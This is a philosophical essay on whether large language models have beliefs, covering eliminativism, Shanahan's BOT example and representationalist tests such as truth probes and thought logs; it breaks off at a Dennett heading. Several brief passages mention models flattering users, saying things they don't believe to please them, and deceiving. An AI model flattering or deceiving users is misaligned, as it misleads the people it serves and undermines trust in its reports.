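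A popular objection to Paul Churchland's eliminativism assumes the theory under dispute. It says that eliminativism refutes itself, because to assert that there are no beliefs is to express a belief. Churchland answers with an analogy borrowed from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone could have told a sceptic about vital spirit that a person without vital spirit is dead, and that dead people don't make meaningful claims. That argument assumes that life requires vital spirit, just as the objection to Churchland assumes that assertion requires belief. Eliminativists still need to explain what assertion is if it doesn't express belief, but the lack of an explanation doesn't make their position self-contradictory.

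It is less clear that folk psychology is a theory at all. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argued that the term is ambiguous. It can mean the generalisations about the mind that people would accept if asked, or whatever knowledge inside them produces their predictions. The two could differ, just as a cyclist who balances well may describe balancing wrongly. An eliminativist who refutes what people say about belief may therefore not discredit the ability that makes their predictions good.

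### Two small networks

The other global argument came from three American authors who looked at how a neural network stores information. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if human memory worked like certain networks of their time. ("Connectionism" is the name for research that models the mind with such networks.)

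Ramsey and colleagues began by raising the standard that an eliminativist has to meet. To eliminate something, one has to show that the new theory contains nothing that the old term could plausibly refer to. Showing that the old theory is worse isn't enough. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus gave a better account of the same planets and didn't show that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that applying this standard is bound to be a judgement call. They insisted only that old terms can't be interpreted so generously that phlogiston counts as oxygen badly described.

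Their next step was to say what common sense takes a belief to be. They called the answer propositional modularity, and it has three conditions:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable, so each has a content, and people generalise about everyone who has a belief with that content.
- Beliefs play a causal role in producing other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

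The authors illustrated discreteness with a man called Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They illustrated causal role with Inspector Clouseau of the *Pink Panther* films. A butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train, but Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which belief did so on this occasion, and the other may have played no part.

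Many psychologists' models of memory had this structure. In a "semantic network", for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a search through memory reached it.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network without such nodes, called Network A. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for an animal and eight for a feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, using back propagation, which measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. They stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network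 also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't among the 16.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, such a network has 68 weights and five "biases", each of which a unit adds to its weighted sum. None of these 73 numbers is the belief that dogs have fur. The network uses many of them to judge that dogs have fur, and many of the same ones to judge that fish have fins. The paper concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a role in a given answer, although that question did make sense for Clouseau.

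They trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. Adding this proposition to a semantic network would take one new node. They found differences between Networks A and B in many places, but no part of B that one could identify with the new belief.

Two networks that start from different random weights will usually differ throughout even if they learn exactly the same propositions, so the widespread differences in this comparison don't show that the new belief is spread throughout the network.

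The codes also make "Fish have eggs" an odd choice. Its string is 11110000 11001000, and the ninth and tenth digits are zero in all of the other 16 propositions. The eight weights from those two input units to the hidden units therefore make no difference to the other 16 answers. Someone could reset them so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they respond to "Fish have legs", which the network judges false. Network B would then have lost one correct judgement and kept the others, much like Henry. A fair reply is that this is an accident of the coding, that the same weights would affect "Dogs have eggs", and that no such group of weights exists for "Dogs have fur". Still, discreteness here depends on the details of a network, and can't be inferred from the fact that most weights contribute to several judgements.

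The paper's remaining argument is that different believers may have too little in common. Many possible networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and the paper argues that they share nothing a connectionist could describe. They form "a chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports laws. The paper credits Jerry Fodor with suggesting this way of putting it. Fodor had used a similar observation about the many forms of payment to argue that economics doesn't need to be reduced to physics. The lack of a common lower-level property therefore favours elimination only if the higher-level similarity must show up at the lower level, which Fodor denied.

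Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if networks of this kind give the best account of human belief and memory, then there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether such networks do give the best account, and remarked that if they don't, the paper would win by default, because a conditional with a false first part is true. Those who find elimination absurd can accept the conditional and conclude that human memory isn't like Network A. Ramsey and colleagues expected this reply, and quoted Haugeland's remark that "one man's ponens is another man's tollens". In a later reply to Andy Clark, Stich described the paper as an argument that certain models are incompatible with the common-sense conception of belief.

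Some critics deny the incompatibility. Bogdan (2015) argues that common-sense psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, without commitment to any particular design of the mind. If so, saying that Henry forgot where the keys are is a claim about what he can now tell us and where he will look, and no discovery about his hidden units could refute it. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly notes that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary idea of tables and chairs, but that this doesn't mean there are none. The argument from networks is therefore a problem mainly for representationalists, who tie belief to internal states.

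### Looking for beliefs in patterns of activation

Representationalists can reply that the separable states exist and that Ramsey and colleagues looked for them in the wrong place. Their paper discusses this objection. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by inspecting a few memory cells, yet someone who understands the system can erase only that sentence. Networks might also have a hidden system of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that this was possible and that finding such a system would seriously undermine their argument, but they added that critics had to show it was likely.

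A more specific proposal is that the belief is the pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values can serve as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point.

Patterns of activation might be separable even when individual neurons aren't. Suppose two neurons have activations x and y, and the network represents how strongly a text concerns France by x + y and how formal the text is by x − y. Both neurons carry both pieces of information, so neither is "the France neuron". But a researcher can change one piece of information without changing the other, because raising x and y by the same amount changes x + y and leaves x − y the same. This works because the two pieces of information lie along different directions in the space of possible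 activations.

Ramsey and colleagues objected that activation patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Their readers had presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. But Network A has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while processing that input, and it can have only one pattern at a time.

The obvious fix is to identify the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. This is close to Chalmers's suggestion that weights encode standing beliefs and activations encode active judgements. Ramsey, Stich and Garon accepted that such dispositions last but denied that they are discrete. The same weights underlie all of them, so no one can say that the disposition concerning the hotel played a role in Clouseau's inference while the disposition concerning the train did not.

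This is a good objection in the case of Network A, but that network could not have done what Clouseau did. It takes one proposition, passes it through a single layer of four hidden units and returns a verdict. It has no intermediate steps at which one belief could lead to another, so we should not expect to be able to identify which belief did.

### From a toy network to a language model

A large language model has many layers, so the question about Clouseau makes better sense for it. Suppose a model learned in training that a hotel closes for the winter and that a railway line has shut, and someone asks whether a guest who claims to have used both in January is lying. While answering, the model may produce activity about the hotel in an early layer that affects later layers. A researcher could suppress that activity and see whether the answer changes, then do the same for the railway. If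 the answer depended on the hotel in one conversation and on the railway in another, the model would have something like the causal structure that Ramsey and colleagues thought a network couldn't have.

Discreteness can also be tested. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examines, among other things, whether changing one of a model's beliefs wrongly changes unrelated ones.

Some old objections also no longer hold for models this large and capable. In 1990 critics said that nobody could train a network to recognise even a few thousand propositions, and that a network would need massive retraining to learn where the keys are, which Henry learns just by being told. A chatbot can correctly answer questions about far more facts than that. If a user tells it that the keys are in the refrigerator, it can use the information in its next reply with no change to its weights. The activations produced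 by that sentence also remain available to later steps of the same conversation, so the objection that activation patterns vanish at once needs qualification.

But none of this shows that the model has a separable state for each belief. Directions in activation space seem better suited to concepts than to whole propositions, and Chalmers thinks a model cannot have a separate feature of this sort for every proposition it can represent. It would have to combine its representations of Paris, France and being a capital, and a representationalist would need to find out how. If nobody could alter how the model stored "Paris is the capital of France" without also damaging "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the 1990 argument would apply to it after all.

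For people, the argument by Ramsey and colleagues depended on a speculative claim that human memory resembles a certain kind of network. A language model is a network, and anyone with access to its weights can study whether it stores information in the way they described. But they also required that the network compete with psychological explanations, not merely show how psychological states are implemented. Researchers can't determine by inspecting weights whether a language model meets this requirement, because a complete description of its arithmetic might compete with a belief explanation or might describe how the model implements the belief.

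### Alice, Bob and BOT

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) made the best-known case for withholding the word "belief" from language models specifically. Shanahan worried that people were describing the new systems in words that suit human beings, and that this would mislead researchers, policymakers and the public. He thought the habit was riskier with systems that hold a convincing conversation than with phones, since nobody is misled when someone says their phone "thinks we're in the car park".

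In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her partner Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, which gives the same answer. Alice might remark that they both knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing for Bob and BOT.

Bob knows that a person has asked him a question, and he means to tell her something she wants to know. If he doubts his answer, he can look at a map, ask someone better informed or debate it with Alice. With BOT, the developers have placed a hidden passage before Alice's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and includes some sample questions and answers. The model then computes how such a text is likely to continue. According to Shanahan, BOT doesn't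 know that a person asked the question or that anyone will read the reply.

He argues against attributing belief to the bare model, the function that turns tokens into probabilities, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Given suitable prompts, it will complete a sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The model carries out the same kind of operation each time, although readers see a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme.

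Shanahan grants that someone might say the model "knows" which words tend to follow which. But knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If they were the same, then knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which isn't a thought. This shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a system with one lacks the other. It would take a separate argument to settle whether beliefs explain anything about the system that next-token prediction doesn't.

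He is willing to say that the model stores or encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he objects to saying that it has beliefs because, he argues, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in response to evidence from the world. The bare model has nothing to check its words against. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT as a whole has beliefs, but he answers no, because BOT can't check anything either.

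This reason is stronger than the one about prediction because it rests on something that Bob can do and BOT can't. It also applies to some systems more than others. Shanahan found it more tempting to describe a system in terms of belief if it regularly consults Wikipedia. He also considered models that accept images, and worried that one might say "dog" because of a kennel in the picture. Another of his examples was SayCan, a robot in which a language model suggests steps, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses sensors to judge which steps are possible. He recommended caution throughout, but said he was not arguing that a system based on a language model could never, in principle, warrant description in terms of beliefs.

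In his 2024 note, Shanahan wrote that people had more than once mistaken him for a reductionist about language models, by which he meant someone who thinks a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore has no beliefs. In the terms used here, that position is elimination, not reduction.

Shanahan says his claim is about the use of words, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means roughly that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be if a person said the same thing. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations where an embodied creature finds something out and changes what it does. For example, one person asks whether a pot is full of water and another goes over and looks, which a simple chatbot can't do.

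He described a series of systems that come gradually closer to that home, from the bare model through simple chatbots to models that can see images, retrieve web pages or run code, and finally to models that control a robot. At each step, people need less caution in speaking of belief. Many current chatbots can search the web, run code and interpret images, so his 2022 verdict on BOT doesn't automatically apply to them. For the chatbot that answers "Paris" from its weights alone, he would accept the user's remark as a loose way of speaking, but not as a description in the full sense of "believes".

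### Who would eliminate belief for language models alone

Shanahan is therefore a poor example of a local eliminativist. Churchland is not one either, because he wanted to replace belief attributions for everyone. He also expected engineers to eventually build real artificial intelligence. On his view, a chatbot could one day be as intelligent as its users, though neither the chatbot nor its users would have beliefs.

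Chalmers discusses the objection, which he attributes to no one in particular, that beliefs and desires are the wrong framework for AI. He replies that even if "belief" and "desire" are poor categories, it is hard to explain an AI system without something like goals and models of the world. That reply would satisfy a reformer who wants better words, and an eliminativist could accept much of it. He also cites John Searle, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for the view that AI systems lack understanding, and adds his own inference that such systems would then probably lack propositional attitudes, including belief. Krzysztof Posłajko's non-realism about belief is a way of keeping the attributions, although it sounds like elimination.

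*AI and World Models* does commit to eliminating belief attributions, but its argument from digital electronics would rule out people's beliefs as well.

A local eliminativist could build a better argument from the 1990 paper: belief requires separable states, people have such states, and language models don't. This argument doesn't also rule out human beliefs, because it relies on a specific difference between the chatbot and the geography teacher. But it needs evidence about the teacher as well as the chatbot. The example of Henry's forgotten keys shows how people talk about memory, not that his brain contains a separate state for each thing he remembers. If researchers found that neither brains nor language models store facts in separable states, anyone who used this argument against the chatbot would have to accept global elimination or give up the requirement that beliefs be separable.

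## The case for reducing beliefs to states inside the model

Representationalists agree with this kind of eliminativist that whether a chatbot believes anything depends on what is inside it, but they are more hopeful about what researchers will find. If researchers can identify a state that represents that Paris is the capital of France and plays the right causal role, and can explain how that state works, they will have reduced the belief to that state.

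People routinely attribute beliefs to one another without looking inside anyone's head. Representationalists therefore have to explain why a chatbot's behaviour isn't enough to attribute beliefs to it.

### Two systems with the same answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reason for reducing beliefs to internal states. He imagined a machine, now called a Blockhead, that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to everything a user might type, given the conversation so far. When the user asks for the capital of France, the machine finds the question and prints "Paris". If the user then asks how it knows, it finds the longer conversation in the table and prints the reply stored there. In one version, the table imitates Block's aunt Bertha. The machine would converse as well as she does, but most people who hear about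 it don't think it believes anything it prints.

A real Blockhead would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the argument requires only that two systems could behave alike while one has beliefs and the other doesn't, because something other than behaviour must then make the difference. In "Real Sparks", Alex Grzankowski uses this argument against judging a language model by its answers alone. An interpretationist can reject the premise and insist that a Blockhead does have beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have beliefs because they can answer questions, and they doubt that anyone needs to look inside the model.

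Even if we accept the argument, it rules out only one way of producing answers. It doesn't show that a believer must have a separate state for each proposition, because there are many ways to answer a question without looking the answer up or storing it as a sentence.

Some critics think that language models do work more or less like Blockheads. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, examines a famous description of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". This could mean only that a model combines words according to how often they occur together, which describes its task but not its method. If it means that the model looks up its replies in a table of remembered text, researchers can test the claim, because a table lacks answers for cases that nobody entered, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12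 lacks the answer to 13 × 12.

In one such test, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Every game opens with one of four moves, and they trained a second version without the games that begin with one of these moves, a quarter of all possible games. When they tested this version on games with all four openings, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99 per cent for the best model trained on complete data. A table of memorized games couldn't have done this. The model may still not play as a person would, since other researchers suggest that it uses thousands of narrow rules to get from board positions to moves.

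Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran another test, using colours. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, then asked it about colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. They then changed which code went with which name but kept the distances between colours the same, so that the model was unlikely to have seen the pairs before. It scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the pairs randomly, it scored only 13 per cent. The scores are low, partly because "wine" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "dark red", but the gap between 36 and 13 is hard to explain unless the model had learned how the colours are related.

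A critic can instead appeal to a looser kind of table that puts similar inputs into the same bucket. Yetman's example is a translator that has learned the French for "cat" and "kitten" and compares words by their pairs of letters. Given the new word "kitty", it finds that "ki", "it" and "tt" match "kitten", and answers *chaton*. Yetman replies that the buckets represent features of the input, so this isn't an alternative to representation. Yetman is right, but the translator's buckets represent spelling, not cats. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, and a user who says that a chatbot believes something about Paris is right only if the chatbot represents the world.

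### What makes an internal state about something

Machine learning researchers call almost any numbers between a network's input and its output a "representation", and in that sense every network has them. Yetman proposes a stricter test. An internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in matters to do with z.
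- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Together these are meant to be sufficient, though perhaps not all of them are necessary. "Information" has its standard mathematical meaning:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the entropy of z, the average surprise on learning its value, and H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows R. Suppose half of all questions put to a chatbot are about France. An observer who can't see inside the model has one bit of uncertainty about whether the next question is about France. If a neuron is active for 90 per cent of the questions about France and 10 per cent of the others, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits for an observer who can see the neuron, so the neuron carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the question is about France.

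Any amount of information meets the first condition, so it is mainly the other conditions that rule candidates out. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. For a driver it represents the streets, because the driver steers by them and does nothing that depends on the ink. "Robustly" means that small changes in circumstances don't spoil the behaviour. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel gets to a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers every route, whereas an explanation in terms of nerve impulses would have to be different each time.

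These conditions don't settle what gives a state one content rather than another. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein review the main philosophical theories of content and argue that language models satisfy the requirements of each.

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's standard, the strictest, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make p more probable. Applying the theory to a language model requires the weaker version, because the training text contains so many mistakes, jokes and novels that probably no state in the model ever matched the facts perfectly. The evidence that a model's states carry information comes from probes, small classifiers that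 read information off a network's activations. Probes for the Othello model, for instance, identified what was on each square of the board with few errors.

Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers, because a state could carry information that the system never uses. This is a real worry for probes. Suppose the Othello model kept only a record of the moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules and replay the game from that record to find the position, even though the model had never computed it. To rule this out, researchers change the state that the probe reads and check whether the model's next move changes to match, as it did in the Othello model.

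Fodor also wanted representations to interact in ways that count as reasoning in folk psychology. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. It memorised its examples at first, but later switched to a general method of placing numbers on a circle and adding them there. This is good evidence that the network was not just using a look-up table, but weaker evidence for folk psychology, because hardly anyone would have predicted that method by asking what a person would do.

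Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Models trained only on text have states for colour words that are arranged somewhat like people's judgements of which colours look alike. But structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because different sets of things can have the same structure. Patel and Pavlick's colour test relied on this by giving every colour a new code while keeping all the distances between colours. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structural theories need to be combined with another theory.

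On the remaining theories, called teleosemantic, what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on what it was selected for. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that helped their ancestors catch flies by responding to small, dark, moving things, so on one account that is what the state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. Adjustments in training are not random, as mutations are, but both processes give the result a function.

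Philosophers have long argued over whether the toad's state represents flies, food or only small dark things, and chatbots raise a similar problem. If training favoured a state because it helped the model predict the word "Paris", the state might represent a fact about France or only a fact about what people write. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a good way to predict text about it. The state could therefore represent a fact about France, but a teleosemantic theorist still has to explain why the state's function is to track the capital and not just the word.

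### From representing to acting

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for having such representations to some degree, though they think language models meet them much better. They leave open whether models also have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations.

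They don't think the lack of a body matters much here, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. In economic games, one version of ChatGPT offered the other player more money if it had previously received such offers itself. Agents that write software provide better evidence. They divide a task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when it fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to make it work. But users set these agents' goals, and an agent that starts every session with no memory of earlier ones doesn't accumulate beliefs as a person does.

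Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because a slightly different wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second answer would be hard to defend on the basis of what the model says, but much easier if researchers could point to a state inside the model that stays the same while its responses vary. This is one reason Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the question sooner than interpretationists.

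### Four standards for a state that counts as belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out the conditions such a state would have to meet. (Levinstein co-wrote both papers.) They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in producing text.

Economists can learn people's degrees of belief without looking inside them by paying for good forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If their actual degree of belief is p, they can expect

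p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

dollars, and this is highest when x = p. A person who is 70 per cent confident expects 79 cents for saying so and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the money and might not want it. Their pessimism about bets now looks somewhat overdone, given how well Smolin and Wilder could predict the responses of capable models to questions that included bets. But consistent responses only establish a quasi-belief, and a representationalist wants to know what produces them.

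The four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy requires that most of the sentences a state marks as true are true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. In their earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect truth. The probes were right about more than 80 per cent of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing, which showed that the probes had detected something other than truth.

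A state is coherent if it marks sentences as true or false consistently, even when they are reworded. A state that marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false would be incoherent. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence alone isn't enough to identify belief, because a state that tracked what is true in a well-plotted novel would also be coherent.

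Uniformity means that a model encodes truth in the same way for every subject, so that a researcher who has learned to read its beliefs about cities can also read its beliefs about job applicants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction in activation space that separates true from false seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard. They would still say that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single belief-like representation. A failure of uniformity is therefore mainly a problem for the researcher. It gives only weak support to eliminativism, because nobody has shown that people store beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in the same way.

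The standard of use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. A probe could identify from the activations which sentence the model has just read, then judge whether that sentence is true using information stored in the probe itself. Its verdicts could be accurate, coherent and uniform even if the model never used an internal marker of whether the sentence is true. The following case would meet the standard. A user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper instead.

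Testing whether a model uses an internal representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If someone changes a representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". But a false belief could lead to almost any sentence, depending on what the model is trying to do, since a truthful model and a deceitful one would use the same belief differently. Anyone running the test therefore has to assume something about the model's aims.

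All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much is enough. They think attributing beliefs to a model would be less useful if none of its states met the standards, and they consider it an open question whether any model has a state that does.

### A log of everything a system thinks

A mark of truth applies to a sentence the model is currently processing. But a user who says that the chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France may mean that it already believed this before anyone asked. Chalmers's proposal, which he calls propositional interpretability, allows for both standing beliefs and active judgements, and also covers desires and other attitudes. Its long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of the attitudes a system has.

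A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement (with credence 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A fuller log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and by what mechanism. If Inspector Clouseau had been a language model, we could tell from such a log whether he suspected the butler because of the hotel or because of the train.

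Logging every standing belief would be impossible because the list would never end. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or the Moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, or letting a researcher search for standing ones that meet some criterion.

A list of active concepts wouldn't be a thought log, though it would be much easier to produce, because the concepts of Paris, France and a capital could all be active whether the model affirms that Paris is the capital of France, denies it, or merely considers it. Researchers have made some progress in understanding how models combine concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues recovered simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, by finding the name and the country separately and then checking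 whether the model had bound them together. Methods for reading off desires or probabilities are much less developed.

The biggest gap is theoretical. The philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from a complete description of him as a physical system. Chalmers poses the same problem for an AI system, starting from its weights, its activations and the relevant facts about its environment. Solving it requires a theory that connects mechanisms with contents, which philosophers call a psychosemantic theory. Chalmers observes that most candidates rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses the state, or both. Information seems to work well for perception, as with neurons that respond to edges, while use seems to work better for abstract concepts such as addition. Nobody has a complete theory, and Chalmers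 expects the project to take decades.

He hopes that AI systems will serve as a testbed for such theories. One difficulty is that a test needs cases in which we already know what the system believes. We can usually ask people what they believe, but whether a chatbot's answers express its beliefs is part of what the theory is supposed to tell us. Simple made-up worlds, where a researcher controls all the facts a model has read, partly avoid this difficulty, but a theory that works for beliefs about a key in a chest may not work for beliefs about politics.

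### Knowledge without stored sentences

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains how a network's weights could contain knowledge of a particular fact, using an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 work on neural networks. A program knows a fact explicitly if it consults a stored statement of it, such as a database entry. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a fact if its answers happen to fit, as a Blockhead's would. Davies called the middle case tacit knowledge. The system stores no statement of the fact, but a single cause inside it is responsible for all the answers that depend on the fact.

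Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies set three constraints. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings, as they do here. Second, inputs with related meanings must lead to their outputs through a common cause, which Davies called causal systematicity. For example, the same part of the network must help complete both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Third, the related inputs must share some feature that makes the network process them through that part.

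A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers as one in which the answers share a common cause. But if a researcher altered the common cause so that it led to "Berlin", every sentence about the Eiffel Tower would end in "Berlin", whereas changing one connection in the memorising network would change only one sentence. This experiment therefore distinguishes systems that Block argued can't be told apart by their behaviour.

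Davies himself doubted that neural networks could meet the last constraint. A network represents coffee with slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs needn't share any feature that could cause the network to process them the same way. Budding replies that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that are close together in a language model, and she thinks this closeness is enough to cause similar processing, even without an identical feature.

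Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "Paris" and "Berlin" are close together even though the network has to treat them differently. Budding's case therefore depends less on closeness than on evidence that a change to one stored fact carries over to paraphrases and mostly leaves other facts alone. Experiments in which researchers edit a model's weights provide some of that evidence, which she calls preliminary.

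Budding deliberately doesn't argue that tacit knowledge amounts to belief. Gareth Evans had earlier pointed out that people use their tacit knowledge of grammar for little besides speaking and understanding, while a belief can serve any project it is relevant to. A cause inside a chatbot that affected only its sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is would be closer to knowledge of grammar. It would look more like a belief if it also affected which train the chatbot advised a tourist to catch.

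### What kind of reduction each proposal offers

The proposals differ in which of Haugeland's kinds of reduction they resemble, though these writers don't sort them that way. Chalmers's proposal comes closest to a reduction by bridge laws. A complete psychosemantic theory would connect descriptions of mechanisms with attributions of attitudes, so a researcher could derive what a system believes from its weights and activations. Fodor's complaint about multiple realisation applies to the theory unless it describes mechanisms abstractly enough to cover very different networks. The theory might do so, because principles about information and use are fairly abstract.

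If a model had a single direction of truth, it would fully satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity. It would also give a bridge law, though only for that model, that the model believes a sentence whenever its activations lie far enough along that direction. Their standard of use goes beyond a bridge law because it concerns how the state works with other states. It therefore belongs to a systematic reduction, as does Yetman's account, in which a representation has a role in a mechanism with other parts.

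Structural theories of content suggest a morphological reduction, since an internal map of colours, like the bundle of optical fibres, works by preserving an arrangement. A reduction to Budding's common causes is systematic if a part of the network looks up the city and passes it to other parts, but morphological if the network stores its facts on top of one another in a single grid of weights. Budding also follows Davies in not requiring the common cause to have a meaning of its own. Without such a meaning, an explanation would show how the chatbot comes to say "Paris" but would not take Haugeland's last step of connecting meanings with physical processes.

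### Who chose the label?

When researchers train a probe to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true, they supply the label "true". The activations are only numbers, so a sceptic can say that the content belongs to the researchers' interpretation and not to the model.

The objection is right about some probes, including the imaginary one that judges the sentences itself. But a label isn't arbitrary just because a person chose it. In the adding circuit described earlier, an engineer read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Suppose someone reads the same wires the other way round. To enter one plus one, they set both inputs low. Both outputs are then low too, and they read the answer as 11, which is binary for three. The engineer chose the label, but how the circuit works determines whether it adds under that label.

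Labels on a network's states can be checked in the same way. A researcher who claims that a state means "there is a black piece on this square" can change it to the state for a white piece and predict which moves the model will make. If the moves don't suit a white piece, the label was wrong. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, don't require anyone to choose a label in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein think this partly answers the worry. But someone still has to name the features afterwards, and the names can mislead. Chalmers mentions a feature that its discoverers labelled sycophancy because it is active when the model flatters people. A model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so the feature may reflect a habit rather than something the model represents.

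A harder version of the objection is that several labels may pass the same checks. On a list of well-known facts, "true" applies to the same sentences as "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to verify online". To separate these labels, researchers need sentences to which only some of them apply, such as popular misconceptions. There will always be some label they haven't thought of, but neuroscientists who say that a neuron detects edges face the same problem, and most of them don't conclude that edge detection is only their interpretation.

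## The case for keeping belief attributions without reducing them

Representationalists have to find the right state inside the chatbot and label it correctly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought that people could be right to say the chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France even if they hadn't found such a state themselves. On his view, they are describing a pattern in what the chatbot does.

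### Three ways to predict a chess computer

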